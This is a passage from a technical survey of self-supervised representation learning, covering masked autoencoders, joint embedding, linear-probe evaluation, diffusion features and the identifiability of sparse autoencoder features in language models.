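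Masking works here because the label affects two pixels and the noise affects only one. It would not help with the two-number images above, since neither number predicts the other. It also would not help if the nuisance were a brightness shared by all three pixels, because the brightness of the others could then be predicted from any one pixel. Real backgrounds are often like this, since a visible strip of sky helps predict the hidden sky beside it.

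Medina Moreira and colleagues prove that a masked autoencoder has an advantage over principal component analysis when the data consist of one shared feature plus independent noise whose strength varies from pixel to pixel. In their setting, the number of images $n$ grows in proportion to the number of pixels $d$, and training averages over all possible masks. If $n/d$ is large enough, the masked autoencoder's direction keeps a positive cosine similarity with the true feature. For principal component analysis, the similarity tends to zero at every fixed ratio, provided that the noise strengths have no upper limit or meet certain other conditions. The theorem does not give the exact ratio at which the masked autoencoder starts to recover the feature. If the noise is equally strong in every pixel, their calculations predict no advantage.

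Their analysis also predicts the cost of reusing masks. According to the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, giving each image $K$ fixed masks instead of a fresh one at every step multiplies the number of images needed to detect a weak feature by

$$1+\frac1K\left(\frac{1}{2\rho(1-\rho)}-1\right).$$

When 75% of the pixels are hidden, this factor is 2.67 for one mask and 1.17 for ten. A small test with the language model BERT-Medium was consistent with this. Its average score over eight language tasks rose from 62.7 with one mask per text to 65.8 with ten and 66.4 with fresh masks.

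### Which features a mask selects

In *From Linearity to Non-Linearity*, Bisulco, Balestriero and colleagues (2025) derive the features of a linear masked autoencoder and show that the patch size and masking ratio (the fraction of patches hidden) determine whether it captures short-range or long-range correlations in the image.

*Understanding Masked Autoencoders via Hierarchical Latent Variable Models* (Kong, Ma and colleagues, 2023) offers a nonlinear account. It assumes that an image comes from a hierarchy of hidden variables, with the kind of object near the top and textures near the bottom. Each mask determines the smallest set of variables that accounts for everything the visible and hidden parts share. If the mask hides only a small patch of fur, the surrounding fur is enough to fill it in, and the shared variables describe texture. If the mask hides almost everything, the few visible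 patches again share mostly low-level information with the rest. Only masks between these extremes can isolate the high-level variables. In the paper's ImageNet experiments, networks trained with 90% masking captured low-level information, as did those trained with 10%.

Kong and colleagues prove that, for each mask, a masked autoencoder recovers the shared variables up to an invertible map. This is the weakest grade of identifiability. The map can be nonlinear, so a linear probe might be unable to recover the variables. The proof requires every step of the hierarchy to be invertible, so that the pixels determine all the hidden variables. It also treats one of the decoder's inputs as random, although real masked autoencoders keep it fixed.

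A user without labels cannot use either theory to choose a mask. In Balestriero and LeCun's linear calculations, masking improved alignment on CIFAR-100 but worsened it on a set of handwritten Arabic digits at every patch size except a single pixel.

Bizeul, Sutter and colleagues (2025), in *From Pixels to Components*, hide principal components instead of patches. Each component usually extends over the whole image, so a mask cannot remove an object completely. With masking ratios tuned on labelled data, the accuracy of a linear probe on CIFAR-10 rose from 50.7% with patches to 59.0% with components. The linear theory cannot explain this gain, because principal components are uncorrelated and a linear network could not predict the hidden ones from the visible ones. The network must have used nonlinear dependencies between the components.

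### Reconstruction against joint embedding

Joint-embedding methods never have to reproduce the background, which suggests that they should cope better with strong nuisance variation. Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, work out when this is true for linear networks. They assume that each principal direction of the data contains either useful signal or nuisance, and that the code has exactly as many dimensions as there are signal directions. The augmentation adds noise of variance $a$ to a direction with variance $v$, where $a$ may differ between directions. With unlimited data, each method keeps the directions with the highest values of

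$$\frac{v^2}{v+a}\ \text{ for reconstruction},\qquad \frac{v}{v+a}\ \text{ for joint embedding}.$$

The second expression is the fraction of the variance that two augmented views share. It does not depend on the overall scale of a direction, because joint embedding requires every coordinate of the code to have the same variance.

Both methods can discard a nuisance direction if the augmentation disturbs it enough. Suppose the augmentation adds noise to the nuisance with $\alpha^2$ times the nuisance's own variance. It also adds noise of variance 0.5 to the signal, which has variance 1, so the signal's value is 0.67 under both methods. The table shows how large $\alpha^2$ must be for the code to keep the signal.

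| Nuisance variance | Reconstruction | Joint embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | any value | above 0.5 |
| 100 | above 149 | above 0.5 |

Reconstruction ignores a weak nuisance even without augmentation, but joint embedding may keep it. For example, a faint watermark that survives every augmentation has little effect on reconstruction error because it barely changes the pixels, but joint embedding may learn it because it is a consistent feature of the image. When the nuisance is strong, reconstruction needs augmentations that overwhelm it, while joint embedding needs only moderate ones.

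When there are several signal directions, let $\eta^2$ be the lowest value of the first expression across them and $\delta$ the lowest value of the second. Van Assel and colleagues prove that reconstruction requires a weaker condition on $\alpha$ than joint embedding if every nuisance variance is below $\eta^2/\delta$, and that joint embedding requires the weaker condition if every nuisance variance is above it. With a single signal direction, $\eta^2/\delta$ is the variance of the signal. If some nuisance variances are below this threshold and others are above it, the result does not establish which method requires the weaker condition.

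More unlabelled data cannot make up for an $\alpha$ that is too small. But given enough labelled examples, a supervised linear model learns to ignore the nuisance under any of these augmentations, because each label appears with many values of the nuisance.

The theory's assumptions are strict, and photographs can violate them because the same direction can contain both signal and nuisance. To test deep networks, Van Assel and colleagues corrupted ImageNet photographs with pixelation, noise and blur, then trained linear probes on the codes. From the mildest to the most severe corruption, accuracy fell by an average of 25.1% of its initial value for a masked autoencoder, compared with 10.5% for DINO and 12.4% for BYOL, both joint-embedding methods. This agrees with the theory's prediction for strong nuisances. The test is indirect, though, because pixelation and blur also destroy useful detail,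 and the methods differ in more than their objectives.

### Fine-tuning, other losses and longer training

Much of this evidence concerns frozen codes and linear classifiers, and fine-tuning narrows the gap. Balestriero and LeCun cite an ImageNet accuracy of about 70% for a masked autoencoder without fine-tuning and 84% with it. Bizeul and colleagues found that masking components instead of patches raised linear-probe accuracy on a medical dataset of blood cells from 78.6% to 95.5%, but after fine-tuning both versions reached 98.1%. An encoder whose codes do badly on a linear probe can therefore still be an excellent starting point for fine-tuning. But because fine-tuning changes the encoder, these results do not show that the frozen codes already contained the information the classifier needed.

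The variance argument also depends on the units we measure error in. If we divided the brightness in the cat and dog example by 10, both numbers would have variance 1, and keeping either one would reduce squared error equally. Text has no direct equivalent of pixel variance, because a masked language model predicts which word is missing. *Predict and Reconstruct* (Boukhari, 2026) added a joint-embedding objective to masked language modelling and found little change in the accuracy of linear probes. On sentiment classification, accuracy was 67.6% with the addition and 68.7% without it. Both models were small and trained for only three passes over the data, so the addition might still help at larger scale.

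A larger code or longer training may recover the missing features. A code with enough dimensions can hold both the high-variance and the low-variance directions, and Balestriero and LeCun note that masked autoencoders' accuracy on ImageNet was still rising after 1,600 passes over the data. But when Medina Moreira and colleagues kept training autoencoders that did not use masking, the reconstruction error could keep falling while the accuracy of a linear probe got worse.

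## How useful the learned features prove when measured

Reconstruction error can keep falling while a code becomes less useful, so we have to test codes on tasks with labels. Most published comparisons use ImageNet and report the share of validation images that a classifier labels correctly from the code. That share depends not only on the training method but also on the type of classifier, the layer that supplies the code, and the network's size and training data. Many claims that one method beats another come from tests in which several of these factors differ at once.

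### Linear probes, nonlinear probes and fine-tuning

A linear probe can separate classes only with flat boundaries. A nonlinear probe is a small network trained on the frozen code, so it can use more of the class information. Fine-tuning also changes the encoder. The ranking of methods can therefore depend on the test.

*Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* (2026) compares two models on ImageNet photographs at 128 by 128 pixels: the variational autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, and SCFM, which learns its code through a generative objective. They almost tied under a linear probe, at 8.00% for the autoencoder and 9.07% for SCFM, but a nonlinear probe widened the gap, giving 12.34% and 27.96%. Fine-tuning can narrow such gaps. The masked autoencoder that Balestriero and LeCun cite gained about 14 points from fine-tuning, whereas a code already at 86% accuracy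 would have to reach 100% to gain as much.

Linear-probe accuracy also depends on where in the network the features are taken from. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) tests a vision transformer with 307 million parameters, a network that cuts an image into patches and combines information across them. Probes on its final output averaged 66.0% accuracy over 18 datasets, while probes on activations from inside the last layer averaged 68.2%. On photographs of food, using those activations raised accuracy from 73.2% to 80.5%.

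Learned features are usually compared with those of DINOv2 and DINOv3, Meta's large successors to the joint-embedding method DINO, but scores for these models are hard to compare across publications. *Rethinking Generative Image Compression at Extremely Low Bitrates* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports 85.99% accuracy for the large version of DINOv2, while *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* (2026) reports 85.39% for the large version of DINOv3. This doesn't show that the older model is better, because the probes were trained differently. Zhang and colleagues trained theirs for 300 passes over the data at each of two learning rates and kept the version with the highest validation accuracy, whereas the DINOv3 probe had 30 passes. If they checked accuracy after every pass, they chose among 600 classifiers. Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound then gives a margin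 of error of about one percentage point on 50,000 images, which is larger than the 0.6-point difference between the scores.

Other differences are easier to overlook. *CanViT* (2026) points out that, for its smaller models, *DINOv3* reported accuracy only on ImageNet-ReaL, which uses revised labels for the validation images. *Geometric Autoencoder for Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that some earlier studies of compressed codes attached the original DINO encoder's summary vector before probing. Part of the score then comes from the original encoder.

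### Why an accurate probe can mislead

Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) argue in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence for a linear representation. They define a linear representation as a code that is a linear function of the factors plus a small remainder, so that the factors account for most of the code's variance. Their argument challenges the common practice of taking a high probe score as evidence that a network has organised its code around the probed factor.

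High linear-probe accuracy does not show that a network has learned the hidden factors, because a network with random weights can also score well. With enough random nonlinear features, some weighted sum of them approximates almost any smooth function of the input. In a simulation with two hidden factors, a linear probe recovered both almost perfectly from an untrained network about 100 units wide. Untrained features also did well in Song and colleagues' digit experiment. A probe result therefore needs an untrained network of the same architecture as a baseline. Low accuracy does not show that the factors are missing, because a network can pack more factors into a code than the code has coordinates, and a linear probe may then fail even though the code is linear in the factors.

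Kutluozen and colleagues propose three further checks. The first, reverse predictivity, predicts the code from the factors:

$$R^2_{\text{rev}}=1-\frac{\mathbb E\lVert f(x)-\hat f(z)\rVert^2}{\mathbb E\lVert f(x)-\mathbb E f(x)\rVert^2},$$

where $f(x)$ is the code and $\hat f(z)$ is the best linear prediction of it from the factors $z$. Suppose a code has 768 uncorrelated coordinates of equal variance, and 12 of them are exactly the 12 factors. A linear probe recovers every factor perfectly, but $R^2_{\text{rev}}$ is only $12/768$, or 1.6%. The highest value that 12 factors could reach is the share of variance in the code's 12 leading principal directions, so Kutluozen and colleagues report results relative to this ceiling.

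The second check tests whether the leading principal directions of the code are linear functions of the factors. The third measures how well a probe trained under one condition performs under another, for example on drawings of the same scenes in a different style.

They applied the checks to a DINOv3 model with a 768-dimensional code, using drawings of four people and two animals with 12 known position values. A linear probe recovered the positions with an average $R^2$ of 0.88, while a network with random weights scored 0.33, or 0.66 after the probe was tuned. Reverse predictivity was 0.18 for the trained network and 0.02 for the random one. In one of the two drawing styles, the trained network reached 35% of the ceiling and the random one 5%. When the probe had to transfer to the other style, the correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained network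 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the random one. DINOv3's code therefore captures positions much better than a random network's, but positions do not dominate it.

The first check also needs care. On dSprites, the trained network allowed better predictions of the factors than a random one ($R^2$ of 0.42 against 0.16) but had lower reverse predictivity. On such simple images, nearly all of the random networks' variance lay in a few directions, which raised their ceiling close to 1. Larger DINOv3 models also recovered positions better even though position accounted for less of their variance, as we would expect from networks that represent many other things too.

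For someone who wants to sort photographs into known classes, accuracy on those classes is the goal. Checks beyond accuracy matter when someone makes claims about how the network works, or when the data will change.

### Adversarial networks and variational autoencoders

GANs provided some of the early evidence that unlabelled images can teach useful features. In 2015 Radford, Metz and Chintala trained DCGAN on ImageNet and used its discriminator's features to classify CIFAR-10 images with 82.8% accuracy. BiGAN's encoder reached about 31% on ImageNet. In 2019 Donahue and Simonyan combined BiGAN with a much stronger generator. Their BigBiGAN reached 56.6% with a standard ResNet-50 encoder and 61.3% with a wider one. But a year later the contrastive method SimCLR reached 69.3% with a ResNet-50. The noise-code theorem shows that the adversarial objective alone does not guarantee such features.

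Variational autoencoder latents do far worse. Zhang and colleagues trained linear probes on frozen codes from several networks, using all 1.28 million ImageNet training images. The probe on the latent of Stable Diffusion 2.1's autoencoder reached 5.62% accuracy, compared with 85.99% for DINOv2 and 0.1% for random guessing. Code size does not explain the gap, since the latent is larger, with 4,096 numbers for a 256 by 256 pixel image compared with 1,024 in DINOv2's summary vector.

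The format of the latent partly explains the low accuracy of linear probes. The latent is a small map of the image, so moving a dog to the left changes which coordinates describe it, and a linear classifier needs separate weights for each position. But the nonlinear probe in *Structured Coupling for Flow Matching* also reached only 12.34% on a similar autoencoder. These autoencoders compress images for faithful reconstruction, so the result may not apply to variational autoencoders with much smaller codes.

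### Masked autoencoders

Masked autoencoders are much closer to the yardstick, especially after fine-tuning. ConvNeXt-v2 has the highest score in Zhang and colleagues' comparison, 86.47%, after training first with masked reconstruction and then with ImageNet labels. The score fits the pattern of good results after fine-tuning, but we can infer little from it about what the masked stage achieved alone.

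*In Pursuit of Pixel Supervision for Visual Pre-training* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents the strongest recent case for training on pixels. The team trained Pixio, a masked autoencoder, on two billion web images. They made the reconstruction task harder, improved the architecture and used the model to help select the images. Pixio matched or outperformed DINOv3 models of similar scale on estimating depth from one photograph, reconstructing scenes in 3D, labelling every pixel by category and robot learning. Most of these tasks depend on spatial detail, which a pixel objective rewards directly. The results do not show that Pixio would also match DINOv3 at classifying whole images with a linear probe.

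### Diffusion models

A diffusion model has no single code, so we obtain one by adding noise to an image, passing the noisy image through the network and averaging one layer's activations over the image. The result depends on both the noise level and the layer.

Ji, Martens and Lucey (2026), in *Should We Skip Diffusion?*, measured how useful the features learned by the Decoupled Diffusion Transformer are on ImageNet. This network has an encoder that extracts features and a decoder that uses them to remove noise. Their first test classified each image by its nearest neighbours in the code. At a noise level of 0.1, where the input is 0.9 times the image's latent plus 0.1 times the noise, the best layer reached 31.1% accuracy in a version with 20 encoder blocks and 21.8% in a version with 12 encoder blocks and the same total depth.

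In linear probes, the best noise level for this network was 0.15, and accuracy fell by 7.8 points between the best encoder block and the encoder's output. Ji and colleagues removed the connections that let early features bypass later blocks, and passed features from all depths to the decoder instead. The drop shrank to 1.2 points, and the Fréchet inception distance (FID) improved from 8.98 to 7.68. These results don't measure purely unsupervised learning, because all of these networks received class labels during training, although Ji and colleagues left the labels out when extracting features.

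A second study shows how easily the choice of layer can distort a comparison. In *From Pixels, Without Pre-training*, Balmaseda, Lin and Yang (2026) trained generators on ImageNet by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion that moves samples from noise to data along smooth paths. The plain generator, trained without labels, produced features that gave a linear-probe accuracy of 11.27%. But these features came from the last block, where the network must produce the image and class information is usually harder to read, so a sweep over layers might well have given a higher score. The same generator trained with class labels gave only 5.30%, possibly because a network that receives the class has less need to infer it from the image.

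The prediction target also affects the features. A diffusion network can predict the clean image, the noise or the velocity, which in flow matching is the clean image minus the noise. We can convert each of these into the others, so they define the same generative process. Liang, Kou and colleagues (2026), in *Residual-Stream Burden Shapes Representation Learning in Diffusion Transformers*, found that the choice of target leads to very different features when the network works on large patches of pixels. For clean patches of 16 by 16 pixels, 8 of the 768 principal directions contain 90% of the variance, while velocity patches need 668. A network that predicts velocity must carry the details of the noise through all its layers, whereas one that predicts the clean image can discard them early. Linear probes classified images much more accurately using features from the network that predicts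 the clean image. That network also generated far better images, with an FID of 10.19 against 139.83.

Liang and colleagues then rescaled the patches so that all directions had equal variance. This removed no information, but classes were now hard to read from the features of the network that predicted clean images, and its FID was 132.95. The high-variance directions therefore helped, which seems to conflict with Balestriero and LeCun's finding that class information often lies in low-variance ones. But the two studies use different directions. Eight directions in each of 256 patches give 2,048 numbers per image, which preserve much more than the first few principal components of whole photographs.

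In *Diffusion Representations for Fine-Grained Image Classification* (Nieto Juscafresa, Mazcuñán Herreros and Sullivan, 2026), diffusion features did best on a specialised task, sorting grey microscope images of plankton into 70 classes, with 500 images per class. All the self-supervised features compared were frozen, with a linear classifier on top.

| Network | Parameters | Preparation before the classifier | Accuracy |
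|---|---|---|---|
| Diffusion model | 57 million | Trained from scratch on plankton without labels | 92.4% |
| Masked autoencoder | 87 million | ImageNet training, then plankton without labels | 84.7% |
| DINOv3 | 87 million | General pretraining, then plankton without labels | 80.3% |
| EfficientNet-B3 | 11 million | Whole network trained with plankton labels | 95.1% |

This is good evidence that diffusion features can be useful, but weak evidence that diffusion is the better objective, because the diffusion model was a convolutional network and the two self-supervised models it was compared with were vision transformers. Nieto Juscafresa and colleagues also used labelled validation images to choose the best of 108 combinations of layer and noise level for the diffusion model. The best combination was an early decoder layer at step 25 of 1,000, where the image is only slightly noisy. They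 suggest that stronger noise leaves only coarse structure, while weaker noise brings back fine variation between individuals of the same species.

The study also found that features can get worse while image quality improves. Late in training, the validation loss rose while FID kept improving. A probe on a checkpoint from this stage gave 88.1%, four points lower than a probe on the checkpoint with the lowest validation loss. Choosing a checkpoint by FID would therefore have given worse features.

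### Generators that borrow features

Many recent generators take features from a joint-embedding model instead of learning them from pixels. One method trains the generator's hidden layers to resemble those of a frozen encoder. In Balmaseda and colleagues' experiments without class labels, two versions of this method, REPA and iREPA, used DINOv2 as the encoder and raised linear-probe accuracy to 63.57% and 65.11%, respectively. They also improved FID from 55.40 to 49.73 and 46.44. When the generator received class labels, both made FID slightly worse.

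Another method, RCG, gives the generator a complete DINOv2 code describing the image to produce, and trains a second model to generate such codes. This lowered FID to 14.27, but the generator's own last-block features reached only 6.54%. A generator can apparently use a code well without reproducing its class information in an easily readable form.

A more direct approach is to generate the learned features themselves. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (2025) keeps a pretrained encoder frozen, trains a decoder to turn its features back into images, and runs diffusion on the features. On ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels, the method reached an FID of 1.51, or 1.13 with guidance, which strengthens the effect of the conditioning during sampling. Zhang and colleagues found a related benefit when they compressed images with three kinds of diffusion model. Diffusion on pixels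 reproduced the original most exactly when many bits were available, but diffusion on pretrained features kept objects recognisable with far fewer bits.

These systems often report excellent probe scores, but mostly because of the encoder they borrow. *DINO-Tok* (2025) reports 84.5% for a representation autoencoder built on a medium-sized DINOv2, which is the accuracy of the frozen DINOv2 features. Its own adapted code reached 85.0%, against 84.9% for DINOv3. These results do show that a code can support both classification and reconstruction. *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* improved reconstruction by summing features from several DINOv3 layers, and linear-probe accuracy never fell by more than 0.3 points.

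### Models trained for both aims

Balmaseda and colleagues also trained a single network, SCION, to generate and classify images without any pretrained parts. Its encoder first processes clean, augmented views of an image, and a contrastive loss trains the resulting summary vector. The same encoder then processes a noisy version of the image together with that vector, and a decoder predicts the clean image. A small additional model learns to generate summary vectors, which lets the network generate images without an input image. The generative loss cannot alter the summary vector directly, but it does train the encoder that computes it.

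After 400 passes over ImageNet, SCION had a linear-probe accuracy of 72.35% and an FID of 8.92, both better than those of any generator that borrowed from DINOv2 under the same recipe. Most of the class information came from the contrastive loss. In 200-pass runs, flow matching alone gave 10.65% accuracy, and adding the contrastive loss raised this to 65.43%. Contrastive training alone gave 71.76%, about six points more than the simple combination. Using the summary vector as a hint and adding a term that keeps the noisy and clean codes consistent closed almost all of this gap, bringing accuracy to 71.32%. Average accuracy on eight other datasets was slightly higher with joint training, at 79.73% against 77.68%.

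*CoRe* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) generates images and captions in the same codes that it uses for classification. The model trains on about 12 million captioned images. A contrastive loss brings the codes of an image and its caption together, while a diffusion process in the code space has to recover the pixels and words. Linear-probe accuracy on ImageNet was 73.48%, against 72.34% for a model with the same encoders, data and number of steps but only the contrastive loss. The contrastive-only model was better at labelling individual pixels with a linear probe, but CoRe was better with a stronger readout. Sui and colleagues conclude that generation makes the code retain more information, while contrastive training organises it.

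However, the gain of 1.1 points may come from a part of CoRe's training that the contrastive model's training lacked. CoRe also compares its generated images with the originals using the features of two frozen networks, DINOv2 and VGG16, and uses the errors to train the encoder. VGG16 learned its features from ImageNet labels.

### Comparisons on equal terms

The table lists the main ImageNet results, all from linear probes on frozen codes. Results from the same source use the same data and probe protocol unless the table notes a difference, but numbers from different sources are not directly comparable.

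| Code | Training and readout | Accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 autoencoder | Reconstruction; whole latent | 5.62% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DINOv2, large | Joint embedding on 142 million images; summary vector | 85.99% | Zhang and colleagues |
| DINOv3, large | Joint embedding; last layer; shorter probe training | 85.39% | *Improved Baselines with Representation Autoencoders* |
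| Flow matching | ImageNet, 400 passes; average of last block | 11.27% | Balmaseda and colleagues |
| Flow matching with iREPA | Same, plus features copied from DINOv2; average of earlier block | 65.11% | Balmaseda and colleagues |
| SCION | ImageNet, 400 passes; summary vector | 72.35% | Balmaseda and colleagues |
| SCION | ImageNet, 200 passes; summary vector | 71.32% | Balmaseda and colleagues |
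| Contrastive loss only | ImageNet, 200 passes | 71.76% | Balmaseda and colleagues |
| CoRe | 12 million captioned images, plus frozen DINOv2 and VGG16 in the loss | 73.48% | Sui and colleagues |
| Contrastive loss only | 12 million captioned images | 72.34% | Sui and colleagues |

Differences in training are often larger than differences in protocol. *A Controlled Study of Self-Supervised Image and Video Pretraining under Limited Resources* (Englert and Dubbelman, 2026) reports that DINOv2 was originally trained on 142 million images with a network of 1.1 billion parameters, while the masked autoencoder used 1.28 million images and 304 million parameters. The batch sizes and numbers of updates imply that each model processed about two billion images, counting repeats, so the masked autoencoder saw each image about 1,600 times, compared with about 14 times for DINOv2.

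Englert and Dubbelman compared DINOv2's objective with masked reconstruction, diffusion and the prediction of hidden features, training each method on the same videos with the same image encoder for 80,000 updates. They then froze the networks and trained small task-specific heads for classification, pixel labelling, action recognition, tracking, and estimating depth and camera movement. DINOv2's objective gave the strongest overall results. Adding masked reconstruction of video to it substantially improved classification and pixel labelling but worsened tracking and estimates of camera movement.

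Joint embedding therefore still produces better general-purpose frozen features when data, architecture and number of updates are equal. It is less certain that it would do so with equal computation, because each DINOv2 update processes several views of each image with two networks, while a masked autoencoder's encoder processes only the visible patches. Stopping at 80,000 updates may also put masked autoencoders at a disadvantage, since they keep improving for a long time. Englert and Dubbelman limit their conclusion to this number of updates.

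Pixio's large-scale results on spatial tasks contradict any general claim that joint embedding is superior. Diffusion's lead on plankton has not yet been tested with equal architectures and an equal search over layers. Stable Diffusion's autoencoder and DINOv2 differ in data, size and readout, which could account for some of the 80-point gap between them, but no change of probe described here comes close to closing it.

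Joint training has the best-controlled evidence, but that evidence supports only the more modest claim that a model can learn to generate images with little loss in the quality of its features. With the same data and number of passes, SCION came within half a point of contrastive training on ImageNet while also learning to generate images, although each of its training steps required more computation. Neither SCION nor CoRe shows that learning to generate makes a code better for classifying whole images.

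## Whether sparse autoencoders find the features a network uses

A code can support accurate classification even when nobody can say what its individual coordinates mean. The same is true of a language model's activations, the vectors that its layers compute for each token (a word or part of a word). A single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because the network represents more features than it has dimensions, which works as long as only a few features are active at a time. A feature here is a property of the text, such as being a legal citation, that the network represents by a direction in activation space.

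Researchers train sparse autoencoders on these activations to separate the features again. The autoencoder expands each activation into a much longer code that is mostly zeros, and researchers hope that each coordinate will match one feature that people can understand. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a more ambitious hope of listing every feature in a model and using the list to check, for example, that the model will never lie.

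### The objective and a small example

For an activation $x$ with $n$ coordinates, the encoder and decoder compute

$$z=\sigma(W_e x+b_e),\qquad \hat x=W_d z+b_d,$$

and training minimises

$$\mathbb E\Big[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^{m}|z_j|\Big].$$

The code $z$ has $m$ coordinates, often 16 to 64 times as many as $x$. The function $\sigma$ replaces negative values with zero, $b_e$ and $b_d$ are learned offsets, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The columns of $W_d$ form the dictionary, and a learned feature is one coordinate of $z$ together with its column. The columns have length 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the code and lengthening the columns, without making the code sparser. A popular variant called TopK drops the penalty and keeps only the $k$ largest coordinates for each token.

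Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, for example $(0,1)$, $(0.87,-0.5)$ and $(-0.87,-0.5)$. Suppose the encoder takes the inner product of the activation with each true direction and sets negative results to zero.

| True strengths | Activation | Code |
|---|---|---|
| $(1,\,0,\,0)$ | $(0,\,1)$ | $(1,\,0,\,0)$ |
| $(1,\,1,\,0)$ | $(0.87,\,0.5)$ | $(0.5,\,0.5,\,0)$ |
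| $(0.7,\,0.5,\,0.3)$ | $(0.17,\,0.3)$ | $(0.3,\,0,\,0)$ |

The code is exact when one feature is active. With two active features it halves their strengths, and with three it misses two of them. The last row comes from *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which proves that a simplified sparse autoencoder recovers the true features in the limit where hardly any activation contains more than one. A better encoder could correct the errors in the second row but not those in the third. The three directions add up to zero, so strengths of $(0.4,0.2,0)$ produce exactly the same activation as $(0.7,0.5,0.3)$.

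### When the true features are recoverable

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) treats the task as identifying a generative model, which consists of a distribution over concepts and a rule that turns concepts into activations. If we replace the concepts with an invertible function of them, we can't detect the replacement from the data when the new concepts still follow an allowed distribution and some allowed rule turns them into the same activations. To prove identifiability, we therefore find the replacements that meet each condition and check that only harmless ones, such as reordering, meet both. The 45-degree rotation in the earlier disc example meets both conditions.

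For sparse autoencoders, this method gives a classic result from dictionary learning. Suppose each activation is an exact linear combination of at most $s$ features. The spark of a dictionary is the smallest number of its columns that are linearly dependent. If

$$\text{spark}>2s,$$

the activations determine the dictionary up to the order and scale of its columns. The factor of 2 arises because the difference between two codes with $s$ active features each has up to $2s$ nonzero entries. If both codes gave the same activation, those $2s$ columns would be dependent. The three directions above have a spark of 3, so the condition holds for $s=1$ but not for $s=2$.

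In high dimensions the spark condition is easy to satisfy. Directions in general position in $n$ dimensions have a spark of $n+1$, which allows up to $n/2$ active features, or 384 for the 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small, an early language model. The other assumptions are harder to meet. The theorem requires unlimited, error-free data, and every combination of $s$ features must be possible. Real text rules out some combinations, since text about a lion always mentions an animal. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that, without further assumptions, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate two features that always occur together. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the usual sparse autoencoder doesn't enforce the spark condition, and they leave open what happens when the assumed model is wrong.

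With imperfect reconstruction, it isn't enough for columns to be independent, because nearly dependent columns let very different codes produce almost the same activation. Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore use a restricted isometry condition on the dictionary $D$,

$$(1-\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2\le\lVert Dz\rVert^2\le(1+\delta)\lVert z\rVert^2,$$

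which requires decoding to roughly preserve the length of a code. Checking every possible combination of features would take far too long, so they require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. Together with enough variety in those combinations, this makes the codes nearly identifiable. Their definition of identifiability is that separate training runs agree. As with disentangled codes, such agreement is necessary for finding the true features but not sufficient.

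Nelson and colleagues identify three ways in which ordinary sparse autoencoders depart from the theory. First, the autoencoders' codes cannot be negative, so the dictionary often contains both a direction and its near opposite, which violates the condition if both are active. Second, training does not enforce a well-conditioned dictionary. Third, the encoder is a single linear layer with a threshold, although finding the best sparse code is computationally hard even for a known dictionary.

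They also prove that a fixed dictionary may not determine the codes. For example, if the dictionary contains the horizontal, the vertical and both diagonal directions in the plane, the activation $(3,1)$ can be written as 3 steps along the horizontal and 1 along the vertical, or as about 2.83 and 1.41 steps along the two diagonals. Both codes use two features and reconstruct the activation without error. Nelson and colleagues' modified autoencoder, which allows negative codes, reconstructs better and is more stable than the standard TopK version.

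*Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) gives a training algorithm that adjusts the encoder's offsets and provably recovers all the features under the paper's statistical model. *Complete or Sparse* (2026) proves that individual features can be recovered from mixed representations if the features are sparse and the true mixing matrix satisfies the spark condition. These theorems could explain why sparse autoencoders can work, but applying them to a language model requires knowing that its activations fit the assumed models.

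### How sparsity can favour the wrong dictionary

Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give an example in which each object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. Suppose the network represents these six properties by perpendicular vectors of length 1, so that a blue square is the sum of "blue" and "square" and has length $\sqrt2$. Both dictionaries in the table reconstruct every object perfectly.

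| Dictionary | Learned features | Active per object | Sparsity penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 6 | 2 | $2\lambda$ |
| Combinations such as "blue square" | 9 | 1 | $1.41\lambda$ |

The objective favours the nine combinations over the six properties the network uses. With TopK and $k=1$, only the combinations can reconstruct the objects. The recovery theorem doesn't rule this out because it assumes that the number of learned features equals the true number, which nobody knows for a language model.

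The sparsity penalty can favour a wrong dictionary even when the number of features is right. Suppose one feature means "starts with L" and another means "lion". The word "lion" activates both, for a penalty of $2\lambda$. If the autoencoder instead points the "lion" column along the sum of the two directions, the penalty falls to $1.41\lambda$ and the reconstruction is still perfect. The learned "starts with L" feature then activates for other words starting with L but not for "lion", which researchers call feature absorption. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) proves that hierarchies of concepts naturally lead to feature absorption, and that zero reconstruction loss does not guarantee interpretable features.

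Larger dictionaries also split broad features into narrower ones. Leask and colleagues cite a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, that split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Both levels of detail can be useful, so splitting isn't always a mistake, but it makes the list of features depend on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

### A test with known features

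Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated artificial activations from 3,200 features, each a random direction in 100 dimensions, with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct dictionary size and sparsity. When all features were equally common, three of the four designs they tested explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no true features. One, BatchTopK, matched only 3 of the 3,200 with a cosine similarity above 0.8. The fourth design, TopK, recovered 99.9% of the features, so the data contained enough information to find them.

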